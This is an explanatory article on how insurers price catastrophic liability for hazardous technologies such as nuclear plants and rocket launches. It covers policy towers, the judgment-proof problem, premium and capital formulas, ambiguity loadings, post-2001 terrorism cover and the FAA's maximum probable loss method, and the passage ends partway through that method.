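# How insurers price catastrophic liability for high-value, high-risk technologies

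## What catastrophic liability insurance covers and who is involved

Catastrophic liability insurance pays outsiders when an accident at a hazardous activity injures them or damages their property. It covers accidents that could lead to hundreds of millions of dollars in claims. Launch companies, nuclear operators and the owners of refineries and chemical plants all buy it. Accidents on this scale are rare, so insurers have few past claims to base a premium (the price of the cover) on. Insurers of nuclear plants therefore have to rely much more than motor insurers do on engineering and on judgement about what could go wrong. Insurers now face a similar difficulty with companies that train the most capable AI models.

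### Liability cover and property cover

Liability insurance pays for harm to a third party, someone outside the insured activity who can claim against the insured. Property insurance pays for damage to the insured's own rocket, reactor or plant. US nuclear operators buy the two separately. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, operators buy $500 million of liability cover for each reactor site. The Commission, which licenses the plants, also requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the reactor and site after an accident. The liability policy comes from American Nuclear Insurers and covers injury, property damage and some environmental clean-up. The property policy comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the utilities.

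The Commission introduced the property requirement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania because it was concerned that operators might be unable to pay to clean up their own sites. Insurers paid about $71 million, including litigation costs, for harm the accident caused to outsiders.

The value of the insured object is a poor guide to the liability it can create. If a $10 million rocket falls on a crowded building, the claims depend on the harm to the people inside. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Shavell (1986) gives more ordinary examples: a fire in a nightclub or hotel can cost more than its owner is worth, and spoiled food or a harmful drug can exhaust the assets of a large company. The cost of replacing the object limits a property claim, but liability depends partly on what courts award. *Dealing with an Extra Digit* (2025), by the law firm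 Covington, describes US claimants who demand, and sometimes get, nine or ten figures for injuries and damage that would earlier have brought eight or nine.

### Liability regimes

A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, up to a maximum called the limit. The insurer's risk therefore depends in good part on legal rules, as well as on the technology itself.

Under negligence, an injurer owes compensation only if it took less than due care, so a careful company may cost its insurer only the expense of a legal defence. Under strict liability, an injurer owes compensation for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The insurer can no longer avoid paying by showing that its customer took due care, and can dispute only what caused the damage and how much the damage is worth. Premiums for the same activity should therefore be higher under strict liability.

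Nuclear law goes further and channels liability to one party. Under the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty on nuclear liability, the plant's operator is strictly liable and nobody else is liable, even if a supplier's defective part caused the accident. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) gives two reasons: victims avoid long lawsuits over who was responsible, and insurers can commit all the cover they can offer to the operator, because suppliers and builders no longer need their own nuclear liability policies. The treaty leaves finished radioisotopes for medicine and industry to ordinary law, because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and insurers already cover them routinely.

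Channelling has both a disadvantage and an advantage for insurers. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually sue whoever else was at fault. The Paris Convention allows this only against an individual who caused the damage on purpose, or where a contract expressly provides for it. The operator's insurer therefore pays for damage caused by suppliers' mistakes. However, an insurer that also covers the plant's suppliers will not receive several claims from one accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that this exclusive liability lowers insurers' total risk and lets them offer an industry more cover, and he recommends it for AI developers.

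Nearly all nuclear regimes channel liability to the operator in some form, according to *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, an article in the *European Energy and Environmental Law Review*. Some, such as the Paris Convention, use legal channelling, while others use economic channelling, in which victims may still sue a supplier but the operator's cover pays.

### The parties to a $500 million programme

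The insured is the company that buys the cover. Its broker takes the risk to insurers and negotiates on the company's behalf. An underwriter at each insurer decides whether to accept the risk, on what terms and at what price. Reinsurers sell insurance to the insurers for part of the insurers' own risk.

One insurer will seldom supply $500 million of liability cover alone, so brokers stack policies from many insurers into a tower. *Professional Liability* (DeLucca, 2019), a training presentation by an actuary at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, puts the largest purchases by public companies at about $500 million and adds that few insurers will commit $25 million or more to one customer. These figures are for cover against professional and management errors, but brokers build other large liability programmes in the same way.

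Suppose a company buys a limit of $500 million above a retention of $10 million. The retention is the part of a loss that the company bears before any insurer pays. Each policy above the retention covers a layer, which is the part of a loss between two set amounts. The table applies this hypothetical programme to losses of $300 million and $700 million.

| Slice of the loss | Who bears it | Share of a $300m loss | Share of a $700m loss |
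|---|---|---|---|
| First $10m | The company (retention) | $10m | $10m |
| $10m to $60m | One primary insurer | $50m | $50m |
| $60m to $110m | Two insurers, $25m each | $50m | $50m |
| $110m to $260m | Six insurers, $25m each | $150m | $150m |
| $260m to $510m | Ten insurers, $25m each | $40m | $250m |
| Above $510m | The company | $0 | $190m |

In the smaller loss, each of the ten insurers at the top pays $4 million. In the larger loss, the insurance runs out and the company owes $200 million, including the retention. The retention is the part of the risk that the company keeps for itself. PropertyCasualty360's *Excess Coverage and Deductibles* (2015) uses a ruling by a federal court in Utah to explain why it is not a kind of insurance.

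Insurers that share a layer usually let one insurer lead. PropertyCasualty360's *Quota Share Arrangements in Excess and Umbrella Liability Policies* (2026) gives the example of four insurers that each take 25% of a $20 million layer, with the other three accepting the lead insurer's terms, exclusions and claims handling. Insurers in different layers often agree less. The law firm Wiggin and Dana reports a case in which insurers higher up refused to pay, arguing that the insurer below them had not properly used up its limit. Different layers may also fall under the laws of different states. Wiggin and Dana's *New Excess Program to Benefit Policyholders With $100M of Coverage Available* (2025) describes one alternative, a single layer of up to $100 million that typically sits above a $10 million primary policy.

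Higher layers cost less for each dollar of cover because fewer losses reach them. Insurers express this as the rate on line, which is the premium for a layer divided by the layer's limit. A slide from a Casualty Actuarial Society reinsurance seminar (2019) shows a programme that starts above a $25 million retention and ends at $600 million. The rate on line is 10% for the lowest layer, which covers $50 million, and 2.5% for the highest, which covers $300 million. At those rates, the full lowest layer would cost $5 million, and the full highest layer, with six times as much cover, would cost $7.5 million. But in the liability towers that DeLucca describes, the market price of each successive layer "rarely follows any actuarial assessment of loss exposure".

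Many liability policies set one limit for all claims in the policy period, and legal costs often count towards it. The $500 million that American Nuclear Insurers offers is the limit for all claims over the whole life of a site's policy, so payments for one accident reduce what remains for the next.

US nuclear operators get $500 million of liability cover from a pool, a group of insurers that share one class of risk in fixed proportions, rather than from a tower of layered policies. American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that writes US nuclear liability. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, which concentrates the risk in the pool. The regulator ensures that operators carry the cover. If a loss exceeds $500 million, every reactor owner owes a retrospective premium, which is due only after such a loss. Congress has committed to consider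 further relief if that money also runs out.

### Claims-made and occurrence policies

A claim can arrive long after the accident. Radiation injuries may take many years to appear, and courts resolved the last of the Three Mile Island litigation in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The insurer and the insured therefore have to agree in advance which policy will cover such a claim.

An occurrence policy covers accidents that happen during the policy year, whenever the claim comes in. A claims-made policy covers claims reported during the policy year, even for earlier accidents, as long as they didn't happen before the policy's retroactive date. That date is usually the day the insured first bought claims-made cover. If a leak in 2026 leads to a claim in 2029, the insurer that wrote the 2026 occurrence policy pays from a premium it set three years before it heard of the claim. With continuous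 claims-made cover, the 2029 insurer pays from the premium it set for that year.

Those three years affect the accuracy of the price a good deal. In *Rating Claims-Made Insurance Policies*, the actuaries Marker and Mohl compared the prices of claims-made and occurrence policies after a crisis in US medical malpractice insurance had pushed one large insurer, St. Paul, to switch its doctors to claims-made cover. In their example, each year's claims come equally from accidents in that year and in each of the four years before. Each of these five parts is now $200, and the insurer expects it to grow by $20 a year. Next year's claims-made policy should then cost $1,100, since every part will have grown once. Next year's occurrence policy should cost $1,300, because most of its claims will arrive later, after more growth.

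If the true growth is $30 a year, the claims-made premium is 4.5% too low and the occurrence premium is 11.5% too low. If people also start reporting claims later than the insurer expected, the occurrence shortfall rises to 17.7%, while the claims-made shortfall stays at 4.5%. The claims-made insurer also needs no reserve for accidents not yet reported, although it earns less investment income because it holds the premiums for a shorter time.

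The insured gives up some security in exchange. The 2026 leak is covered only if the insured still has a policy in 2029, and an insurer that expects a claim can raise the price or decline to renew. A company that closes or changes insurers may have to buy tail cover, a separate policy for claims that arrive after its last claims-made policy expires.

*The U.S. Casualty Market 2025 Update* (2025), by the reinsurer TransRe, describes three types of US liability policy. The occurrence form is still the most common. Insurers use claims-made policies mainly for high-risk products such as pharmaceuticals. The third type, the Bermuda Form, covers accidents that the insured reports during the policy period.

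### The judgment-proof problem

A company can lose no more than it owns. In Shavell's example, a person who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm would lose $30,000 whether the judgment was for that amount or for the full $100,000. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof, and a large company can be judgment-proof too if the possible harm is large enough.

In Shavell's simple model, a company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. An accident causes harm *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it spends too little on care.

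Suppose a utility has $200 million of assets and a plant that could cause $1 billion of harm, two figures that Shavell uses. If the chance of the accident is 1% a year, and a safety system costing $1 million a year would lower it to 0.8%, the system would reduce the expected harm by $2 million a year, twice its cost. The utility's own expected loss would fall by only $400,000 a year (0.2% of $200 million), so it would not install the system.

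The same utility has a stronger reason to pay for the system under a negligence rule. If courts treat the system as part of due care, the utility can avoid liability altogether by spending $1 million a year on it, while its expected liability without the system is $2 million. Shavell finds that, for this reason, limited assets generally reduce a company's care less under negligence than under strict liability, although a company with very few assets will neglect care under either rule.

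Insurance would cover the missing $800 million, but the utility has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million a year, of which $8 million would pay for harm beyond the utility's assets. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and one that dislikes risk buys none until its assets pass a critical level. Because a utility can lose no more than its assets, it may also choose a nuclear plant whose full expected cost exceeds its benefits.

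A legal duty to insure makes the utility pay, through its premium, for the risk of the whole $1 billion loss. If the insurer can verify the safety system, it can charge $8 million with the system and $10 million without, and the utility will spend $1 million on the system to save $2 million. If the insurer cannot verify it, the premium is the same either way. The fully insured utility then has no financial reason to take even a $300,000 measure with the same effect, which it would have paid for before it was insured to protect its own $200 million.

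This loss of incentive under insurance is moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by leaving part of each loss with the insured, inspecting its operations, tying the premium to its precautions or refusing cover (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in his conclusions. He cites studies of environmental liability, including the economist Judson Boomhower's work on drilling, as evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits their losses and that compulsory insurance can help. He also notes that, in theory, a company near bankruptcy may spend freely on safety because the money would otherwise go to claimants. This effect fades as accidents become less likely, so it helps little with rare catastrophes.

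Lawmakers could instead require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the harm. Shavell objects that such a rule shuts out companies that could afford the expected cost of their accidents. A chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000 but a worst case of several million dollars, and a requirement to hold $2 million would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) again finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

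Nuclear law mostly relies on insurance, partly for the incentives it creates and partly so that money is available to compensate victims. The Paris Convention obliges operators to hold insurance or other financial security for their liability. US law requires each nuclear site to carry the maximum liability insurance commercially available (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The $500 million figure therefore reflects how much coverage insurers are willing to sell, and a severe accident could cost far more.

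## Calculating a premium when large losses are rare or unseen

An insurer that sells $500 million of cover needs a price even if no customer has ever made a claim that large. It starts with the average amount it expects to pay per year. It then adds its expenses, a return on the capital that backs its promise to pay and, where the probabilities are uncertain, an allowance for that uncertainty. For a rare catastrophe, the expected payment is often a small part of the price.

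### The premium formula

Without the allowance for doubt, the formula is:

*premium = expected loss + return required on allocated capital + expenses*

The loading is the part of the premium above the expected loss. If a loss would either leave a layer untouched or use all of it, the layer's expected loss is the yearly chance of a loss that reaches it multiplied by its limit. If a loss could use only part of the layer, actuaries draw an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that a loss will be larger than each amount. The layer's expected loss is the area under the curve between the layer's lower and upper ends.

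Allocated capital is the money the insurer must be able to draw on in a very bad year. *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* (2013) defines it as *K = ρ(L) − E[L]*, where *E[L]* is the expected loss and *ρ(L)* is the amount the insurer must be able to pay at a chosen level of confidence. The insurer's owners could invest the allocated capital elsewhere, so they require a yearly return *η* on it, and the policy has to earn *ηK*.

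Expenses include commission, brokerage, inspections and claims handling. *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) lists similar items for reinsurance and adds that market conditions and the relationship with the customer can also affect the rate an underwriter quotes.

The table below applies the formula to a $500 million layer with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of total loss. The figures are illustrative and assume that owners require a 10% return and that expenses are $1 million a year.

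| Allocated capital | Expected loss | Return on capital | Expenses | Premium | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $0.5m | $0.5m | $1m | $2m | 0.4% |
| $25m | $0.5m | $2.5m | $1m | $4m | 0.8% |
| $100m | $0.5m | $10m | $1m | $11.5m | 2.3% |
| $500m | $0.5m | $50m | $1m | $51.5m | 10.3% |

The return on capital exceeds the expected loss once the insurer allocates more than $5 million, or 1% of the limit. An insurer that set aside the whole $500 million would need a return 100 times as large as the expected loss. Counting the premium towards the $500 million would lower the price only to about $46.8 million.

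Loadings are large even where claims are common. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) cites a finding by Jung and Jung that the median ratio of expected loss to premium in US homeowners' insurance is about 28%.

### How much capital one layer needs

The choice of risk measure can greatly change how much capital an insurer holds against a layer. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that the insurer has only a stated small probability of exceeding. At 99.5% confidence, the value at risk of the $500 million layer on its own is zero, because the chance of any loss is 0.1% and the measure excludes losses in the worst 0.5% of years. An insurer that relied on this measure would hold no capital against the layer.

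Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses in the worst 0.5% of years. A fifth of those years have the $500 million loss and the others have none, so the average is $100 million. Subtracting the expected loss leaves $99.5 million of capital, close to the figure in the third row of the table.

Some models base the loading on the volatility of the loss instead of calculating capital. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) prices catastrophe cover at the expected loss plus 0.55 times the standard deviation, a factor taken from survey work on natural disasters. For the $500 million layer, the standard deviation is $15.8 million and the loading is $8.7 million, about 17 times the expected loss. If the chance of total loss fell to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would fall by 90% but the price before expenses by only about 70%, and the loading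 would be 55 times the expected loss.

Diversification reduces the capital needed for each policy, because the same capital can back many policies that are unlikely to have large losses at the same time. *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* gives the capital charge per policy for *N* similar policies as *η(ρ(L_N)/N − E[L])*, where *L_N* is their total loss. The next table applies this formula to 100 copies of the $500 million layer, again with expected shortfall at 99.5% and a 10% return.

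| Portfolio | Capital per policy | Yearly charge per policy |
|---|---|---|
| One policy alone | $99.5m | $9.95m |
| 100 policies, independent losses | $9.3m | $0.93m |
| 100 policies, a tenth of each one's risk from a shared event | $18.3m | $1.83m |
| 100 policies, all lost in the same event | $99.5m | $9.95m |

If losses on different policies are independent, the charge falls by about nine tenths. But if a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of the risk, each policy needs nearly twice as much capital as it would with independent losses, and insurers seldom know how large the shared part is. *Correlation Ambiguity, Diversification Fragility, and Insurance Pricing* (2026) models an insurer that knows only a range for the correlation between its insurance losses and its investments. At a fixed loading, a wider range usually makes the insurer worse off and never helps it. The harm grows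 with the size of both positions, and changing the loading can shift part of it to customers.

Reinsurance lowers the charge by moving risk to a more diversified company. An insurer with only the $500 million layer needs $9.95 million a year for its capital, while a reinsurer with 100 independent layers needs $0.93 million. The reinsurer can therefore take most of the layer at a price that suits both. Catastrophe bonds move risk to outside investors, who earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. *Utility indifference pricing of derivatives written on industrial loss indexes* (2014) presents a model in which an insurer that issues such bonds can lower its premium and keep the same expected net income.

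### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses have a heavy tail when the probability of a very large loss falls slowly as the amount rises. The table compares two invented exceedance curves that both start with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a loss above $10 million. On the thin-tailed curve, the excess over $10 million follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $50 million. The heavy-tailed curve follows a Pareto distribution in which the probability of exceeding an amount halves each time the amount doubles.

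| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss above $100m | 1 in 605 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $500m | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected yearly loss to a layer from $500m to $1bn | $28 | $69,000 |

An insurer could hardly distinguish these curves from claims records. In 1,000 site-years (a site-year is one site operating for one year), it would expect ten losses above $10 million on either curve, and one or two above $100 million. Yet the expected loss to the high layer differs by a factor of about 2,500. The heavy-tailed curve also has no finite average loss without a policy limit, so the insurer can price the cover only because it has a limit.

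Using an average for an uncertain input can leave out some of the largest losses. *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* simulated accidents that kill many insured people at once. One set of runs varied the share of victims with insurance at random, and another fixed it at its expected value. Fixing the share lowered the calculated cost of two of the three reinsurance contracts, because those runs left out accidents in which an unusually large share of the victims were insured.

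### Pricing with no claims at all

Suppose an underwriter has never seen a claim from a certain kind of plant. Most of the engineers it consults put the yearly chance of a total loss at 1 in 10,000, but a few think a flaw in the design makes it 1 in 100. The underwriter gives the first estimate 90% weight and the second 10%.

The weighted average probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011. More than nine tenths of it comes from the pessimistic estimate, which the underwriter thinks is probably wrong. On a $500 million layer, the expected loss is $545,000 a year, compared with $50,000 if the optimistic estimate is right. Research on whether the flaw exists could therefore change the price a great deal, while refining the optimistic estimate will hardly affect it.

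Years without a claim help slowly. If the plants run for 50 unit-years without a loss, the chance of that record is 99.5% under the optimistic estimate and 60.5% under the pessimistic one. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the chance of the record and rescales the results to add up to one:

*new pessimistic weight = (0.1 × 0.605) / (0.1 × 0.605 + 0.9 × 0.995) ≈ 0.063*

The average probability falls only to about 0.0007, and most of that still comes from the pessimistic estimate. The optimistic estimate would account for half of the average only after roughly 240 claim-free unit-years. A single total loss in the first year would raise the average to about 0.0092, more than eight times its starting value.

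Without the engineers, the underwriter would learn even less from the record. Fifty unit-years without a claim are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly claim probability as high as almost 6% per unit. If the plants' design changes or operators move to larger units, part of the old record no longer applies.

The way an underwriter combines expert opinions also affects the price. If two equally weighted experts put the chance of a loss at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000. Expected claims depend on the ordinary average, about 1 in 200, so an underwriter who used the logarithmic midpoint would collect only about a fifth of the expected claims.

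Near misses give more data than accidents do. An underwriter can estimate how often a dangerous precursor happens, such as the failure of one of two safety systems, and multiply that by the chance that the precursor becomes an accident. Five precursors in 50 unit-years, each with a 1-in-50 chance of ending in a total loss, would imply a yearly probability of 0.002. The precursor rate comes from records and depends on honest reporting, while the chance of escalation is usually an engineering judgement. The calculation also leaves out accidents that begin in some other way.

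Scenarios have the same gap. An underwriter lists possible accidents, estimates the harm and probability of each, and adds up the results. John Sinnott, then chairman of the broker Marsh, told senators in October 2001 that loss scenarios for the World Trade Center had included an impact by one Boeing 707, the largest commercial aircraft when the towers were built, but nobody had imagined two fully fuelled 767s. His testimony is in the Senate Banking Committee's *Terrorist Risk Insurance* (2002).

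Trout compares several lines of insurance and concludes that insurers price hazards well once they have recognised them, but fail badly with hazards they have not thought of. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and some insurers' exclusions failed in court. Cyber insurers had allowed for large attacks. The NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, but claims that year came to only 32.4% of US cyber premiums.

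The cyber figures are weaker evidence of accurate pricing than they look. A decade of good results cannot confirm an estimate of a 1-in-250-year loss, because most decades will contain no such loss even if the estimate is far too low. Trout also notes that cyber insurers relied on exclusions and low limits for catastrophic scenarios, which protected their results whether or not the premiums were right.

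Underwriters guard against such errors with a minimum rate on line, a price below which they won't sell a layer however small its calculated expected loss. The minimum is partly there to cover fixed costs. In *When Indemnity Insurance Fails*, the premium includes a fixed cost *γ* and a loading *θ*, so it cannot fall below *(1 + θ)γ* even when almost no claims are likely. A minimum of 1% on the $500 million layer would bring in $5 million a year. If the pessimistic engineers were right, that would cover the expected claims but leave nothing for capital or expenses. One drawback of a minimum rate is that a customer already paying it saves no premium by making its plant safer.

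### How underwriters charge for ambiguity

A probability is ambiguous when experts disagree widely about it. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) brings together three postal surveys on how insurance professionals price risks with ambiguous probabilities. Respondents priced hypothetical risks, some with an agreed probability and others with the same best estimate but "wide disagreement" among experts.

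In the first survey, 463 of 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society sent usable answers. One question asked about warranties on 100,000 computer parts, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failure and a $100 repair cost, so the expected cost was $1 per part. When either all the parts would fail or none would, the median actuary asked for about $1.22 per part if experts agreed on the probability and about $11 if they disagreed. The second price equals the expected cost at an 11% chance of failure. Each median comes from at most 22 answers.

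The extra charge was largest for the rarest losses. For parts that would fail together, disagreement multiplied the median price by ten at a probability of 1 in 1,000, by nine at 1 in 100 and by two at 1 in 10. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) had reported the same pattern in experiments, which also found that people who set prices as insurers disliked ambiguity more than those who set them as consumers.

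The second survey went to underwriters at 190 insurance companies, and 43 companies replied. The table converts their average answers into premiums for a best-estimate loss of $1 million with a 1-in-100 chance. The expected loss is $10,000 in every case, and respondents were told to leave out expenses and profit.

| Hazard | Probability and loss known | Probability ambiguous | Loss uncertain | Both |
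|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

The third survey went to 1,390 reinsurance and specialist underwriters, but only 123 gave valid answers. For an unnamed hazard with known odds, they asked for a premium slightly below the expected loss. For a defective product with an ambiguous probability and an uncertain loss, they asked for about 3.4 times the expected loss. In follow-up interviews, reinsurers said they would probably accept a risk on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected an important fact was missing or doubted the quality of the information. A company that wants cover for a new hazard may therefore gain more by opening its records to insurers than by offering a higher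 premium.

Part of this extra charge is mathematically justified. If 100 plants may all have the design flaw, their losses are linked even though no single accident hits them all, because the flaw would make every plant dangerous. With expected shortfall at 99.5%, the capital for each $500 million layer is then about $16.7 million, compared with $9.7 million if the underwriter knew that the probability was 0.0011. Kunreuther and colleagues accept this reasoning for independent losses. But it doesn't justify charging more for parts that all fail together, because the insurer then faces a single gamble with the same average odds whether or not the underwriter knows the probability. The actuaries added most for ambiguity in that case, which suggests that they dislike ambiguity itself.

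The loadings can also compound. One actuary in the first survey multiplied a $35,000 expected loss by a "conf factor" of 1.25. An underwriter who doesn't know about that adjustment may add another, and so may a reinsurer. Three loadings of 25% would nearly double the price. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters record their adjustments so that the company can spot duplicates.

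These surveys are over 30 years old, few people answered some of the questions, and the respondents had no money at stake. They are better evidence that underwriters charge for ambiguity than of how much they charge today.

### Terrorism cover before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, US insurers covered terrorism without pricing it. Commercial property policies had come to cover damage from every cause they did not specifically exclude, and they did not exclude terrorism. Insurers considered an attack too unlikely to justify a change in premiums, underwriting or reserves, according to *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012). The bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995 did not change this. *Terrorism Insurance 2005* (Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, Cato Institute, 2005) explains that past losses had been small and mostly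 unconnected.

The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $32.5 billion, nearly twice the previous record. Early estimates had ranged from $40 billion to $70 billion, according to *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting*. Most reinsurers cut their terrorism cover sharply or stopped selling it. By late October, 17 of the 25 largest property insurers that the broker Marsh dealt with had told it they would exclude terrorism immediately. By early 2002, 45 states allowed insurers to exclude it from commercial policies other than workers' compensation.

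Chicago's O'Hare airport became the standard example of the new prices. The city had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of liability cover against war and terrorism. Its insurer cancelled the policy, and a renewal would have cost $6.95 million for $150 million of cover. Trout reports that the ratio of premium to cover rose more than 275-fold. The Cato Institute article takes the figures from a 2003 presentation by the economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell, but Chicago's chief financial officer, Walter Knorr, had already given them to the Senate Banking Committee on 25 October 2001.

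The rate on line therefore rose 278-fold, from about 0.017% to 4.63%. Later accounts round the new premium down to $6.9 million, which makes the rise 276-fold. Knorr gave the increase as 28,956% because he rounded the old price of $1,000 of cover down from 16.7 cents to 16 cents and reported the ratio of the new price to the old as if it were the increase.

His testimony also shows that the usual account is wrong on three points. The policy covered Midway airport as well as O'Hare. It was liability insurance with its own premium, so this cover had been cheap but not free. The $6.95 million was a renewal quote that the city had not yet accepted.

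The 278-fold figure also compares different amounts of cover. Lower layers cost more per dollar of cover, so the first $150 million of the old cover probably accounted for more than a proportional share of the premium. At most, it accounted for the full $125,000, in which case the price of that layer rose about 56-fold. The true rise for the same cover is therefore between 56-fold and 278-fold.

Higher estimates of the chance of an attack probably explain only part of this. If the new premium had covered only expected claims, it would have implied a total loss about once every 22 years. Capital had also become scarcer, and the loss of reinsurance left insurers with more of each risk. The Federalist Society's *Should the Federal Government Backstop Insurance Industry Terrorism Coverage?* suggests that the lost capital mattered less than insurers' reluctance to cover a peril they could not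 estimate and that might produce enormous losses. According to the Cato Institute article, many insurers after the attacks considered how much they could lose in one place but not how likely that loss was.

Prices also varied widely between customers. The San Diego Tribune (2002) reported that an insurer offered the managers of San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, whose ordinary policy had included terrorism, $90 million of separate terrorism cover for $550,000 a year. That is a rate on line of 0.6%, about an eighth of the Chicago quote. The managers declined, partly because the insurer also required them to buy $10 million of property cover for $1.2 million.

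Prices fell after Congress agreed in late 2002 to share future terrorism losses with insurers. In early 2003, terrorism cover added about 10% to the cost of property insurance. By the third quarter of 2004, the median had fallen to about 3.5%, according to data from the broker Aon in the Cato Institute article. In the first three quarters of 2004, about 45% of the businesses and public bodies that renewed property policies through Marsh also bought terrorism cover.

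## Estimating the largest credible loss from a rocket launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues US launch licences, estimates how much harm an accident could do to third parties and requires the licensed company to carry liability cover for that amount. The FAA has almost no claims to work from, so it has to estimate the loss from imagined accidents. About 1,000 US launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved outsider, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by a committee drawn from the aerospace and aviation industries.

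### The 1-in-10-million threshold

The required amount is based on the maximum probable loss (MPL), which an accident will exceed only with a stated small probability. The eCFR's *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (2006), the government's online text of the rule, sets that probability at 1 in 10 million per launch for harm to third parties. The company must carry the least of three amounts: the MPL, $500 million, or the most cover that the world market offers at a reasonable cost. It can set money aside instead of buying insurance, but most companies buy insurance. The FAA sets one amount for ground work before the launch and another for the flight, with separate amounts for government property. The federal government may pay part of any loss above the required cover.

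The maximum probable loss (MPL) is not a worst case, though it is easy to mistake for one. The FAA's guidance, *Financial Responsibility*, states that it is "NOT the maximum possible loss".

The FAA set the threshold so that companies would have to carry some insurance, not by calculating how much risk they or the government ought to bear. In 1996 it reasoned that safety rules at federal launch sites already kept the chance of any third-party casualty to about 1 in 1 million. A threshold of 1 in 1 million would therefore have made the MPL zero, and nobody would have needed insurance. The agency doubted that Congress had intended this, so it chose 1 in 10 million, which produced what it called a "reasonable and measurable amount" of cover.

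The probability applies to each launch. If a country made 100 launches a year and each had exactly a 1-in-10-million chance of exceeding its MPL, such a loss would happen about once in 100,000 years.

### The method used until 2015

From the early 1990s the FAA used what it called the overlay method. Analysts estimated the area over which debris from a broken-up rocket would kill or seriously injure people without shelter. They combined that area with the local population density to estimate the number of casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries.

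Suppose the debris would cover 0.02 square kilometres in a district with 1,000 people per square kilometre, and so cause 20 direct casualties. The rest of the calculation was simple:

- 20 direct casualties × 1.5, to allow for fires and collapsed buildings near the launch site = 30 casualties
- 30 casualties × $3 million each = $90 million
- $90 million + 50% for property damage = $135 million

Each casualty in the final count therefore added $4.5 million to the required cover. The table gives third-party amounts from the FAA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements as Determined by the Maximum Probable Loss (MPL) Process* (2016).

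| Rocket (year of licence) | Launch site | Before flight | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas V 401 (2007) | Cape Canaveral, Florida | $6m | $45m |
| Atlas V 411 (2006) | Cape Canaveral, Florida | $3m | $112.5m |
| Antares 230 (2016) | Wallops, Virginia | $9m | $90m |

If the FAA applied its standard factors to the two Atlas licences, the flight amounts correspond to 10 and 25 casualties. The requirements for two versions of the same rocket at the same site thus differed by a factor of 2.5.

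This arithmetic doesn't show how likely a $135 million loss is, or how much worse a rarer accident could be. That was the broadest objection in *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Insurers routinely simulate tens of thousands of events to find the probability of each size of loss, while the FAA estimated a single scenario. One risk modeller told GAO that an accident rare enough to meet the 1-in-10-million test would probably involve far more casualties than the FAA predicted.

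GAO also questioned the flat 50% for property. Modelling companies usually estimate building damage first and use it to estimate casualties, because a collapsed building injures more people than a damaged roof. The FAA and its outside consultants had already advised against the flat percentage in 2007, after finding cases with few casualties and very large property losses.

FAA officials replied that the method was reasonable and gave cautious results. They said they had compared it informally with alternatives, which always produced lower amounts, but they had kept no records that GAO could check. They also doubted that simulation would be more accurate when its inputs were so uncertain. Outside experts disagreed on this point, and one thought launch accidents were not understood well enough to model the way insurers model hurricanes.

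### The risk profile method

The FAA had been looking for a replacement since 2003. In a 2017 report to Congress, the FAA dates the change to April 2015, although GAO mostly gives April 2016. The new method, called the risk profile method, produces an exceedance curve for casualties:

1. Analysts simulate thousands of accidents. These cover every foreseeable moment of failure and every way the rocket might behave afterwards, and each accident has its own probability.
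2. For each accident, a computer model predicts explosions and where each fragment of debris will land, and works out whether it will hit a person or building or land nearby.
3. The model records the casualties from each accident as a whole number.
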